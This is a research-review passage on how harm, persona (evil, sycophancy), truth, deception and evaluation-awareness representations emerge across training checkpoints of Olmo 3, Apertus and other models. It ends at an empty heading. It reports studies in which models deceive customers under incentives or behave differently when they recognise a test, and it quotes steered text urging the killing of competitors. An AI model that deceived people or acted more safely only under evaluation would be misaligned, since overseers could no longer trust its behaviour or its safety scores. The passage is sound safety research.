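Maruyama and Pace tracked the average activations for each group of prompts. The averages for all seven harm categories shifted at the same times and by similar amounts, and so did the average for harmless prompts. They shifted once by a large amount at the start and several times by smaller amounts later. Activations in every group also clustered far more tightly around their average. If learning about harm had caused these shifts, the average for harmless prompts should have moved differently.

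Studies of ordinary features also show large changes early in training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It used a crosscoder, which breaks activations down into a shared list of features and gives each feature a separate direction and strength at every checkpoint. If a feature's strength is near zero at a checkpoint, the model does not yet have that feature.

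Some features existed in the random weights and faded during training. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. At about the same time, most features in the smaller model changed direction so sharply that their old and new directions were nearly unrelated, and then rotated slowly. Ge and colleagues found that before this point, the models were mainly learning how often words and pairs of words occur.

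The timing matches two of the safety results. Category similarities in Olmo 3 changed sharply by about step 1,000, and probes on OLMo-2 first separated moral from neutral words at 2.1 billion tokens. Both changes may simply mark when a language model begins to form features of any kind. The comparison is rough because the three models differ in size, data and batch size.

Features keep developing long after this point. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features and found that more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31. In another Pythia study, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), some features changed from detecting particular word fragments to representing abstract groups of words, even after accuracy on the task had levelled off. A concept of harm could become more abstract in the same way while its AUROC stays at the maximum.

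The dates this kind of work gives for when features appear depend on the tool. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which extracts a list of features much as a crosscoder does, but usually from a single model. Across 25 checkpoints of the 12B Pythia, fewer than 3 percent of the subject features were active in the first 1,000 steps, and features for biology and chemistry were inactive until about step 10,000. But Sawmya and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on the last checkpoint. If features rotate as Ge and colleagues describe, it would miss an early feature that pointed in a different direction. The same problem affects steering with early harm directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives another reason for caution in its title, since sparse autoencoders and crosscoders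 are often judged by such metrics.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the broad phases that does not depend on any particular topic. They reproduced the collapse, expansion and compression of activations in a small mathematical model with only two conditions: some words are much more common than others, and the model has fewer dimensions than words. They also measured an expansion during SFT and DPO in a Llama-based assistant, followed by compression during reinforcement learning. The phases are only correlated with the models' abilities, but the study shows that large changes in geometry can occur without any safety-related cause.

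The shift at SFT needs to be compared with shifts in unrelated concepts. Tsatsos made this comparison for base models that another developer had fine-tuned on 800,000 worked answers from a stronger model. Across all the models he studied, the harm direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to 0.82). In the models fine-tuned on worked answers, 38 control directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. The old probes still worked almost as well as before, so even a clear rotation is weak evidence that a model has gained or lost a concept.

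During SFT in Olmo 3, the directions for privacy and hate speech moved closer to the direction for general harm. Rotation of the whole activation space can't alone explain this, because it would leave the angles between categories unchanged. This shift is the study's best candidate for a change specific to harm, although uneven stretching of the space could also produce it. Most of the other movement looks general. To distinguish harm-specific changes from general ones, a researcher would have to track directions for unrelated subjects, such as cooking or sport, through the same 39 checkpoints.

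## Evil and sycophantic traits in Olmo 3 and Apertus

The harm directions in Olmo 3 concerned how the model represents other people's requests, not its own tendency to behave badly. In a May 2026 paper, Moskvoretskii and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL traced four character traits through 17 checkpoints of the same 7B model, then repeated the work on the 8B Apertus. The traits were evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. Humour is harmless, so it is a useful comparison for the other three.

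### Making and scoring a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for finished assistants, which researchers can tell to act evil. Base models don't reliably follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them text to continue. Each text first described a man called Alex, either as someone who wants people to suffer or as someone devoted to their wellbeing. It then set up a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and stopped mid-sentence.

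The researchers combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 situations to make 100 prompts for each version of Alex. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it expressed the intended character, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations over the tokens the model wrote. Both versions of Alex face the same situations, so the subject matter largely cancels out.

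To measure the vector's effect, the researchers steered the model on 20 new situations with no description of Alex and took ten short continuations of each. The effect is the average trait score with steering minus the average without it. For example, if the continuations average 2 for evil without steering and 18 with it, the effect is +16.

In one test on the finished base model, the evil vector added 11.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5, so it probably left many continuations almost unchanged and made a few very cruel. Human raters agreed with the automated judge 91 percent of the time, but they were tested on easy cases, where the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70.

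### When the vectors begin to work

The table shows the effect of steering each checkpoint with its own vector. Changes marked "ns" were not statistically significant.

| Tokens | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| 8.4 billion | Trait absent | Incoherent | Incoherent | Trait absent |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | Trait absent |
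| 21 billion | +8.7 (ns) | +8.8 (ns) | +13.6 | +1.2 (ns) |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4 | +17.5 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| 5.93 trillion | +19.0 | +30.4 | +32.0 | +8.9 |
| Finished base model | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

Three traits first yielded a usable vector at 12.6 billion tokens, which the paper reports as 0.22 percent of pretraining. The steered text at 21 billion tokens is crude, but the trait is recognisable. Without steering, the model wrote that Alex would respond to business competitors by producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

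Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels had almost no effect at the five checkpoints where the researchers tested them. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary way doesn't explain the result.

The early effects were unsteady, though. Sycophancy did not pass the significance test consistently until 126 billion tokens, and the published significance values are not corrected for the number of tests. The effect for evil doubled between about 12 billion and 29 billion tokens, then varied between 10 and 20 points for the rest of the run, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it as reaching its maximum by about 12 billion.

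They suggest that evil is easy to steer early because it is simple and common online, while humour takes skill that the model is still acquiring. That is plausible, but they did not count how often each trait appears in the training text. They also steered humour at a different layer and less strongly (0.3 of the average activation size, against 0.5 for the other traits), which may partly explain why steering it had a small effect.

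The order in which the other three traits formed is unknown, because all three became measurable at the same checkpoint, the first at which the model wrote coherent text expressing them. Their vectors could have formed before then. Olmo 3 may have distinguished cruel characters from kind ones when it could read about them but not yet write about them. Building the vectors from the same pre-written passages at every checkpoint would remove the dependence on the model's writing ability.

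Once the method works, a checkpoint's writing ability is also a poor predictor of how strongly its vector steers. The share of continuations that passed the filter generally rose during pretraining, but vectors from checkpoints with a low share could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

### An early vector and a late one

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to their final versions. The similarity then rose steadily, with most of the increase early in pretraining.

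Two vectors can have a low similarity and still capture the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built evil vectors for the finished base model from dialogues and short stories. Vectors from the three kinds of text had similarities below 0.5 to one another, but each raised evil scores on the other kinds of text, although one of these effects was not statistically significant. A persona vector therefore partly captures the form of the writing. Changing the judge made much less difference, since vectors built with another model's scores had similarities of at least 0.93 to the originals.

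The content of the evil continuations also changed. The researchers used categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister to distinguish harm done as a means to an end, for pleasure, for an ideal, or in response to a wounded ego. Harm for pleasure became more common early in training. The other categories kept roughly the same order of frequency throughout, possibly in part because the set of prompts was fixed.

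### Steering the finished assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added vectors from base-model checkpoints to the activations of the fully post-trained assistant. The last row shows the effect of a vector built from the assistant itself.

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 (ns) | No vector |
| 42 billion | +0.9 | +3.2 | −0.4 (ns) | 0.0 (ns) |
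| 210 billion | +5.2 | +9.0 | −0.1 (ns) | +0.2 |
| 1.25 trillion | +1.0 | +9.0 | +2.3 (ns) | 0.0 (ns) |
| 2.97 trillion | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| 5.93 trillion | +8.0 | +9.8 | +6.9 | +1.4 |
| Finished base model | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| Assistant | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

The paper's summary, that vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant, fits the sycophancy results well but overstates the results for evil. The earliest evil vector changed the assistant's score by less than a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect until about halfway through pretraining.

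### What DPO suppressed

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that DPO does most to suppress harmful traits. They base this largely on steering each of the three post-trained models with its own vector, but they also steered all three with the vector from the finished base model:

| Trait | Vector | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Model's own | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
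| Evil | Base model's | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | Model's own | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Sycophantic | Base model's | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | Model's own | +2.5 (ns) | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Impolite | Base model's | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | Model's own | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |
| Humorous | Base model's | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

The drop at DPO is clear, but for evil it follows a rise at SFT. The researchers attribute this rise to vectors being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. The finished assistant responded to its own evil vector about as much as the base model did to its own.

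The base model's vector gives a fairer comparison because it stays the same while the model changes. By this measure, DPO roughly halved the effect of steering toward evil, impoliteness and humour, but reduced the effect for sycophancy by only a fifth. Since the effect fell as much for humour, which is harmless, as for evil, DPO probably made the assistant harder to steer in general.

The comparison also casts doubt on the paper's claim that SFT suppresses impoliteness. The SFT model barely responded to its own impoliteness vector, but the base model's vector raised its impoliteness score by 20 points. The researchers applied the base vector at a different layer and with greater strength, which may explain some of the gap, but the SFT model could still become rude when steered.

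These numbers don't measure how often the assistant behaves badly without steering. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that the safety-related values expressed by the same series of assistants increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. Most of the decrease came from the model refusing less often. The two findings are compatible, because an assistant can refuse fewer requests and also be harder to steer towards cruelty.

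### The replication on Apertus

The Apertus checkpoints are about 210 billion tokens apart, so the first one comes 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. Olmo 3 was steerable for three of the traits long before it had trained on that many tokens. The Apertus checkpoints therefore can't confirm the 0.22 percent figure, but the first one already responded to vectors for evil (+10.9) and impoliteness (+22.9).

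Vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness worked very well on the Apertus assistant by the end of pretraining, reaching +29.8 and +28.7. Both were inconsistent before about 2.9 trillion tokens. Impoliteness began to transfer in Olmo 3 at almost the same token count, which was half of Olmo 3's pretraining but only a fifth of Apertus's. With so few traits and models, the match may be a coincidence.

Evil vectors transferred poorly from every stage of pretraining. The vector from 210 billion tokens moved the assistant's score by 2.6 points, and the one from the end of pretraining moved it by 4.5. The largest effect in the series, +9.2, came from the checkpoint at 420 billion tokens, although the paper describes evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens as nearly ineffective. The researchers applied the early vectors at twice the strength of the late ones, so we can't tell from these results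 which transfer better.

Some of the loss occurred before post-training. Most evil vectors extracted during the first 2.1 trillion tokens of pretraining had no significant effect on the finished Apertus base model, while the sycophancy vector from 210 billion tokens added 16 points. The direction for evil apparently kept changing during pretraining. A lack of evil text in Apertus's filtered data is a less likely explanation, because the finished base model's own evil vector had a strong effect on it (+32).

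### Emotions that become steerable late

Earlier work had found that steerability emerges much later in pretraining. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, studied Crystal, another 7B model from the LLM360 project. They tried to steer it towards six emotions (anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust) and towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They first fine-tuned every checkpoint briefly on dialogue, because the base model was no use in conversation and, for example, responded to one insult with publicity for a new album.

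To find a direction for an emotion, they paired short scenarios, such as someone cutting in line (anger) with an old photograph of someone lost (sadness). They subtracted the activations within each pair and took the direction along which these differences varied most. Like the harm scores in Olmo 3, their detection score (the ID score) measures how far a new scenario's activations point along that direction. A low score suggests the method has found mostly noise.

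Anger scores looked like noise until 48 percent of the way through training and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68 percent. Steering towards anger also began to work at about that point, although the model could already write angrily when prompted. Fear became steerable relatively early too. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

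On the multiple-choice questions, steering lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later. It began to help at 65 percent of training on one question set and between 90 and 99 percent on the other three. She and colleagues propose watching for the largest jump in the detection score between neighbouring layers as a sign that steering will work. On two of the four sets, though, this jump came after steering had started to help, so it would make a poor early warning.

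The late dates may partly reflect the steering strength She and colleagues used. They added the same multiple of each vector at every checkpoint, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues adjusted for activation size. She and colleagues also give two values for that multiple in Crystal, 40 in their methods section and about 10 in their limitations section. Their detection score isn't adjusted for activation size either, so doubling the activations doubles the score. The 68 percent figure therefore does not contradict the much earlier dates in Olmo 3, which come from a different model, different concepts and text the model generated itself.

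### Why some concepts steer before others

She et al. argue that a model must not only represent a concept but also represent its examples as differing from other text in a consistent direction. Suppose the model's representations of three pairs of angry and neutral sentences differ by (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). The average difference is (2, 0), which is close to all three. If three pairs for sadness instead give (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), the average is (0, 0). The model still separates the sentences in every pair, but there is no single direction in which to steer it.

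Research on finished models supports this account. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts are easier to steer when their individual differences agree in direction, and that the vectors for these concepts stabilize with fewer examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of how well two groups separate were consistently related to steerability across model families. It also cites evidence that the dataset often explains steerability better than the model does. Anger may therefore come before sadness in Crystal partly because ChatGPT wrote clearer scenarios for anger.

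Whether steering works also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how easily a concept could be read at each layer using the model's own output vocabulary. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the best score correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.91. In the finished 1B OLMo-2 assistant, steering at the layer with the best score changed the output, but steering at the middle layer did not. The persona and harm-category studies use one fixed layer for every checkpoint, so they could miss a concept that can be steered at a different layer early in training.

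### Comparison with the harm categories

Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions from before about 420 billion tokens had no reliable effect on the same Olmo 3 assistant. That seems to conflict with persona vectors that work from 12.6 billion, but the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Harm categories | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Text behind the direction | Harmful and harmless requests from two datasets | The model's own continuations about two versions of Alex |
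| Matched subject matter | No | Yes |
| Quality filter | None | Trait and coherence scores above 50 |
| Layer | 15 | 16 or 20 |
| What the researchers scored | Refusals and incoherent answers | Strength of the trait, from 0 to 100 |

The harm and evil directions also represent different things. Steering towards harm makes the assistant treat a question as harmful, so it refuses more often and can become too cautious. Steering towards evil makes the assistant itself give malicious answers.

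The two studies' results barely conflict for evil, the trait closest to the harm categories. None of the vectors from the first 415 billion tokens moved the assistant by more than 5.2 points, and most moved it by less than 2. A judge that only sorts answers into refusals, normal answers and gibberish would probably miss changes that small. In both studies, directions from late in pretraining worked better than the earliest ones.

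Sycophancy is the exception, since its earliest vector already moved the assistant by 4.7 points. The harm study included nothing comparable. The persona method may have helped by producing a better vector, since it compares texts about the same situations rather than two datasets that differ in style. To separate the effect of the concept from that of the method, a researcher would have to build both kinds of direction from the same checkpoints and score each for refusals and malicious answers.

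### Whether post-training creates traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues see their results as support for the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in February 2026. As *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) explains it, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects one and refines it into the assistant. The base model should therefore already contain all the assistant's ingredients. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a looser version, in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers and may carry over unintended values.

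The steering results support a modest form of this idea. Vectors from the finished base model had at least some effect on the assistant for all four traits, so post-training did not build its representations of them from nothing. *Story Imprinting* (2026) points to separate evidence from fine-tuning. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model misbehave much more widely, and features for malicious characters already in the base model help cause that change.

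But the base model's vectors steer the assistant less strongly than the assistant's own vectors do. At the same layer and steering strength, they had 58 percent of the effect for evil, 35 percent for sycophancy and 13 percent for humour. Post-training may have added something to these traits or changed their directions. The gap could also come from the difference in format, since stories about Alex differ from an assistant's replies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not report results for random directions in the assistant, which would show how much of the smaller effects is specific to the trait.

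Steering can't show where the assistant's ordinary behaviour comes from, and results without steering suggest a bigger role for post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used prompts in which a coin toss decides between a harmless task and a harmful one. If heads stands for the harmless task, a model that gives heads a higher probability is favouring the harmless outcome. The post-trained model had this bias, but the base model did not. Supporters of persona selection can reply that the base model had not yet settled on a character with such a preference. But the theory would then allow post-training to create a new preference as long as the model already had the underlying concepts, which would make the theory hard to refute.

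Post-training can also add unintended harmful behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that during DPO, the 7B OLMo-2 model began to comply with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT. Retraining without the DPO examples most closely linked to the change reduced the behaviour by 63 percent. The assistant learned to give these answers from the preference data, though the base model may already have been able to write them.

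## Truth, deception and recognising a test

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced an evil trait whose description includes deception. Steering a model towards that trait shows that it can write deceitful text, but not that it would mislead someone to get a result.

Representing a statement as false, writing something false on instruction, and deceiving someone to reach a goal are easily confused abilities. In the case of the deadly grey lantern mushroom, a model may represent the sentence "The grey lantern is safe to eat" as false. It may also write that the mushroom is safe because a user told it to give wrong answers, without deceiving the user. Or, working as a shop's sales assistant with a target to meet, it may deceive a customer by saying the mushroom is safe, even though it gives the right answer when it has no incentive to lie.

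| Ability | What a test needs | When the test makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Representing falsehood | Matched true and false statements | At any checkpoint, even an untrained one |
| Falsehood on instruction | A model that normally answers correctly and can follow an instruction to answer wrongly | Once the model follows instructions |
| Deception for a goal | Evidence that the model has the right answer, a reason to give another, and no instruction to lie | Once the model can hold a conversation and respond to incentives |

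Researchers can therefore test an early checkpoint only for whether it represents falsehood. If the checkpoint writes that the grey lantern is safe, the most likely explanation is that it hasn't learned that the lantern is unsafe.

### Reading truth during pretraining

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) mainly aimed to use a model's size and the number of labelled examples to predict how well a probe will work. They also probed 12 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 for truth.

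Wu and Wei turned entries from a public database of facts into pairs of sentences, one true and one false. For example, one sentence correctly states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the other says he served in the Marine Corps. The false ending is always true of somebody else, so the ending alone gives little indication of whether the sentence is true. The sentences cover 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and political parties. All the sentences about any one kind of fact went into either the training set or the test set, so the probe was tested on kinds of fact it had not seen.

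Wu and Wei trained a linear probe on one layer's activations at the last token, using up to a million labelled sentences, and tested it on 36,000 others. They report the error as 1 minus AUROC, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0.

| Model | Checkpoint | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Step 10,000 (42 billion tokens) | 0.286 |
| 7B | End of pretraining | 0.151 |
| 7B | End of midtraining | 0.105 |
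| 7B | Finished base model | 0.111 |
| 7B | Post-trained | 0.096 |
| 32B | Step 15,000 (126 billion tokens) | 0.177 |
| 32B | End of pretraining | 0.103 |
| 32B | Finished base model | 0.072 |
| 32B | Post-trained | 0.062 |

The 7B model was already well above chance at its first checkpoint, so it must have risen above chance before 42 billion tokens. Its error kept falling after that, which makes this test more useful over a long training run than one that saturates within the first few billion tokens.

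The drop during midtraining took less than 2 percent of the training tokens and brought the 7B model to about the level of the 32B model at the end of pretraining. The usual changes in data and learning rate at this stage could explain it, but so could the format of the test. Wu and Wei present each sentence as a user's message in a chat, and the probe reads the last token, which belongs to the chat format rather than the sentence. The probe can therefore find information about truth only if the model carries it forward to that token. The instruction data in midtraining could teach the model to do this without making it any better at telling true from false.

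The post-training results fit that explanation. With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final models had errors within 0.002 of one another, so SFT had already produced the whole gain. The gain was larger with only 1,000 labels, where the 7B error fell from 0.21 in the base model to between 0.14 and 0.16 after post-training. Post-training had therefore mainly made truth easier to find with few examples. The effect isn't universal, since two post-trained 27B Qwen models had slightly higher errors than the trend for Qwen base models predicts.

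### What the truth probe detects

Truth probes seem less likely than the harm probes to succeed on an untrained model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

A successful probe may still detect something simpler than truth. All of Wu and Wei's sentences are affirmative, so a probe could learn only that a subject and an ending go together. Such a probe would get "Darnell did not serve in the Army" backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that in early layers, a direction that fails on negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation, against 10 percent for a direction that also handled negation. By the middle layers, the second direction explained more. Wu and Wei read layers at least 40 percent of the way through the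 network, which reduces this problem, but negated sentences would be needed to show when in pretraining the more general direction forms. A probe could also rely on associations with names, because a model can predict from a Japanese name that someone was born in Osaka rather than Lyon.

An earlier series addresses the related question of whether models learn facts before they represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear together. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore predict the next statement better by becoming less confident in the facts it has learned.

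They built an artificial world to work out how much this helps. Each passage makes two statements, which are both true with probability *ρ* and otherwise have random endings. With many possible endings, the benefit of recognising which kind of passage it is approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The benefit of representing truth is 1 bit if half the passages are true but only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are, so in the second case training puts little pressure on the model to represent it. In simulations with 99 percent true passages, a small model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became readable only after about 7,500.

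Ravfogel and colleagues then examined 15 checkpoints of the 6.9B Pythia. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and whether a probe could tell if the statements before it were true:

| Tokens | Facts completed | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 2.1 billion | 1% | 0.47 |
| 6.3 billion | 24% | 0.59 |
| 21 billion | 55% | 0.67 |
| 42 billion | 66% | 0.75 |
| 126 billion | 77% | 0.80 |
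| 300 billion | 88% | 0.83 |

The two abilities grew together, whereas in the simulation they were cleanly separated. The researchers suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training, while the small model's training included all of its facts from the start. The probe scores are also noisy. An AUROC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, and the score dipped to 0.78 near the end before recovering, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

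### Readable before the model can report it

A probe can find information that a model can't yet put into an answer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap across pretraining, though for a different kind of information. Introspection here means a model's ability to report on its own internal activity.

The researchers give the model nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly". As the model processes them, the researchers add a vector to its activations for one sentence, leaving the words unchanged. They then ask the model which sentence was altered. They also use a linear probe to predict the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where its answer should begin. Random guessing is right 11.1 percent of the time.

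In the 32B Olmo 3, the probe was 98.3 percent accurate after 8.4 billion tokens, while the model's own answers were still at chance. In the finished base model, the probe was 99.1 percent accurate and the model's answers were 89.6 percent accurate. The model therefore learned to report the change during pretraining, without any post-training, but well after the probe could detect it.

Part of the early gap may arise because a model trained on only 8.4 billion tokens cannot understand the question, rather than because it cannot introspect. The probe learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had to answer without any. The result also depends heavily on the layer where the researchers add the vector. They chose layer 0 because it gave the finished base model its best answers, and that model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when they used layer 6 instead.

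The probe also scored 37.2 percent on the untrained 32B model, against 11.3 percent with shuffled labels, so random weights can evidently carry traces of a disturbance from one token to later ones. A truth probe's low error at an early checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the model could label a statement as false if asked.

### From falsehood to deception

Studies of models told to lie have used finished assistants. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to be dishonest and judge simple statements incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B mostly complied, and its accuracy fell from 97 percent under a neutral instruction to 10 percent. Mistral 7B's fell only from 96 to 92 percent, but this is little evidence of honesty, because the model had failed to follow the instruction. An early checkpoint would be even worse at following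 it, so its accuracy would be even harder to interpret.

Long and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, the answer it was about to give. The probe could do so whether the instruction was honest, neutral or dishonest. Because it was trained to predict answers, it should not be treated as a detector of deceptive intent.

Base models can also write falsehoods simply by predicting what comes next in a text that already contains false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.6 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones.

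A test of deception has to rule out both explanations. MASK, an honesty benchmark, first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to assert something else. *AgentDecept* (2026), which studies models that use tools, builds its artificial examples from a user's instruction, a source of pressure and a truth the researchers can check. It distinguishes between falsifying information, concealing it and being evasive.

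A model's willingness to lie when told to is a poor guide to whether it will lie when it has only an incentive. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash often deceived simulated customers when instructed to, but did so much less when it had only an incentive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained highly deceptive without instruction.

No published study appears to have tested, across pretraining checkpoints, whether a base model deceives for a goal when given a role and an incentive. Wu and Wei built a dataset in which an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim, but their checkpoint results cover only the plain factual sentences. The agreement dataset would not test for this kind of deception anyway, because the assistant's reply is fixed in advance and the model never chooses whether to mislead anyone. It is therefore unknown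 whether the tendency exists in base models or first appears in post-training.

### Recognising a test

Deception is especially hard to study if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If a model acts more safely whenever it recognises a test, its safety scores will be too high.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator. They then tested whether it separated real ChatGPT conversations from MASK prompts. In all six finished models they studied, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. The direction already separated the two datasets in the Olmo 3 base models, and SFT improved the separation. But the ChatGPT conversations and MASK prompts also differ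 in topic, style and length, and in some layers of the Olmo models the direction did worse than guessing.

The direction in the 7B base model had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to those in its post-trained versions, which is a turn of about 44 degrees. For the 32B model, the similarity was 0.83, or about 34 degrees. The post-trained directions had similarities of at least 0.998 to one another, so SFT accounts for nearly all of the change, as it did for harm. As with the harm directions that Tsatsos studied, the turn may not be specific to the concept.

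Heidari and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the models' output showed any awareness of a test. At least 93.9 percent of each finished model's answers showed none. The judge's scores were barely related to the probe's scores for the same prompts, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer. In most models, random directions correlated with the judge's scores about as strongly as the probe did. The correlation could not have been high, because when 95 percent of answers receive the same score, even a probe that ranked every prompt perfectly would reach only about 0.4. The result also concerns only what models write about being tested, since the study did not measure whether they behaved more safely.

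Steering models towards "evaluation" made them mention tests more often. This effect grew with each stage of training in the 7B Olmo 3, but in the 32B model the base version responded most strongly. The paper's summary describes only the 7B pattern.

Heidari and colleagues did not examine any checkpoints from partway through pretraining. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, sampled five from the 32B run. They gave each one 444 harmful or adversarial prompts and had a judge look for mentions of a test in the model's written reasoning. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned a test. The share of outputs that followed the reasoning format changed more, rising from 0 to 68 percent.

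SFT then raised the rate of mentions, DPO lowered it sharply and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average over the checkpoints studied. The training data explain the rise at SFT well, because 21 percent of a sample of the SFT example answers mentioned a test. They don't explain the fall at DPO. As a reader of the LessWrong version pointed out, DPO should have encouraged mentions, because they were more common in the preferred answers (8 percent) than in the rejected ones (1.6 percent). Another commenter noted that some passages counted as awareness were about a user testing the AI's limits, which a model can suspect without suspecting that it is in a safety evaluation.

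*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested how the 7B Olmo 3 base model and its assistant behaved when the same 20 tasks were labelled as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user or as a standalone request. The base model's rates below are calculated from the assistant's rates and the reported differences between the two models.

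| Label | Base: refused | Assistant: refused | Base: harmful help | Assistant: harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 26% | 59% | 26% | 4% |
| Live user | 36% | 55% | 20% | 7% |
| Standalone request | 26% | 48% | 20% | 6% |

The assistant was most cautious when told it was being evaluated, while the base model was most cautious with a live user. Burnat and Davidson conclude that post-training reversed the reaction. In the table, however, the evaluation label did not change the base model's refusal rate compared with a standalone request, so for refusals, post-training may have created a response to the label rather than reversed one.

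Even this result is tentative, because the assistant's refusal rates under the evaluation and live-user labels did not differ significantly, and the difference between the two models' reactions was only borderline significant. When a second judge rated the answers, the assistant still gave less harmful help under the evaluation label, but its contrast with the base model was no longer significant. The base model's outputs also averaged 433 tokens and the assistant's 31, so what the judge counted as a refusal may not mean the same thing for both models.

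## Whether refusal exists before safety training

The Olmo 3 base model in Burnat and Davidson's test refused some tasks before any post-training. Two competing accounts describe how such refusals relate to those of a finished assistant. In the first, pretraining supplies knowledge of harm, and safety training creates the refusal decision from scratch. In the second, the base model already has a working refusal mechanism, which safety training strengthens or connects to more kinds of request.

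A base model can write "I'm sorry, but I can't help" simply because its training data included similar text. The web has contained many examples of chatbots declining requests since ChatGPT's release in 2022, and Olmo 3's midtraining included instruction data. A base model's refusals therefore don't settle the dispute, which is about whether the finished assistant refuses through the same internal mechanism.

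*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made an early argument that chat models inherit their refusal direction from pretraining. It reported that this direction also responds to harmful prompts in base models, so safety training may repurpose the direction rather than create it.

### The refusal direction in Olmo 3

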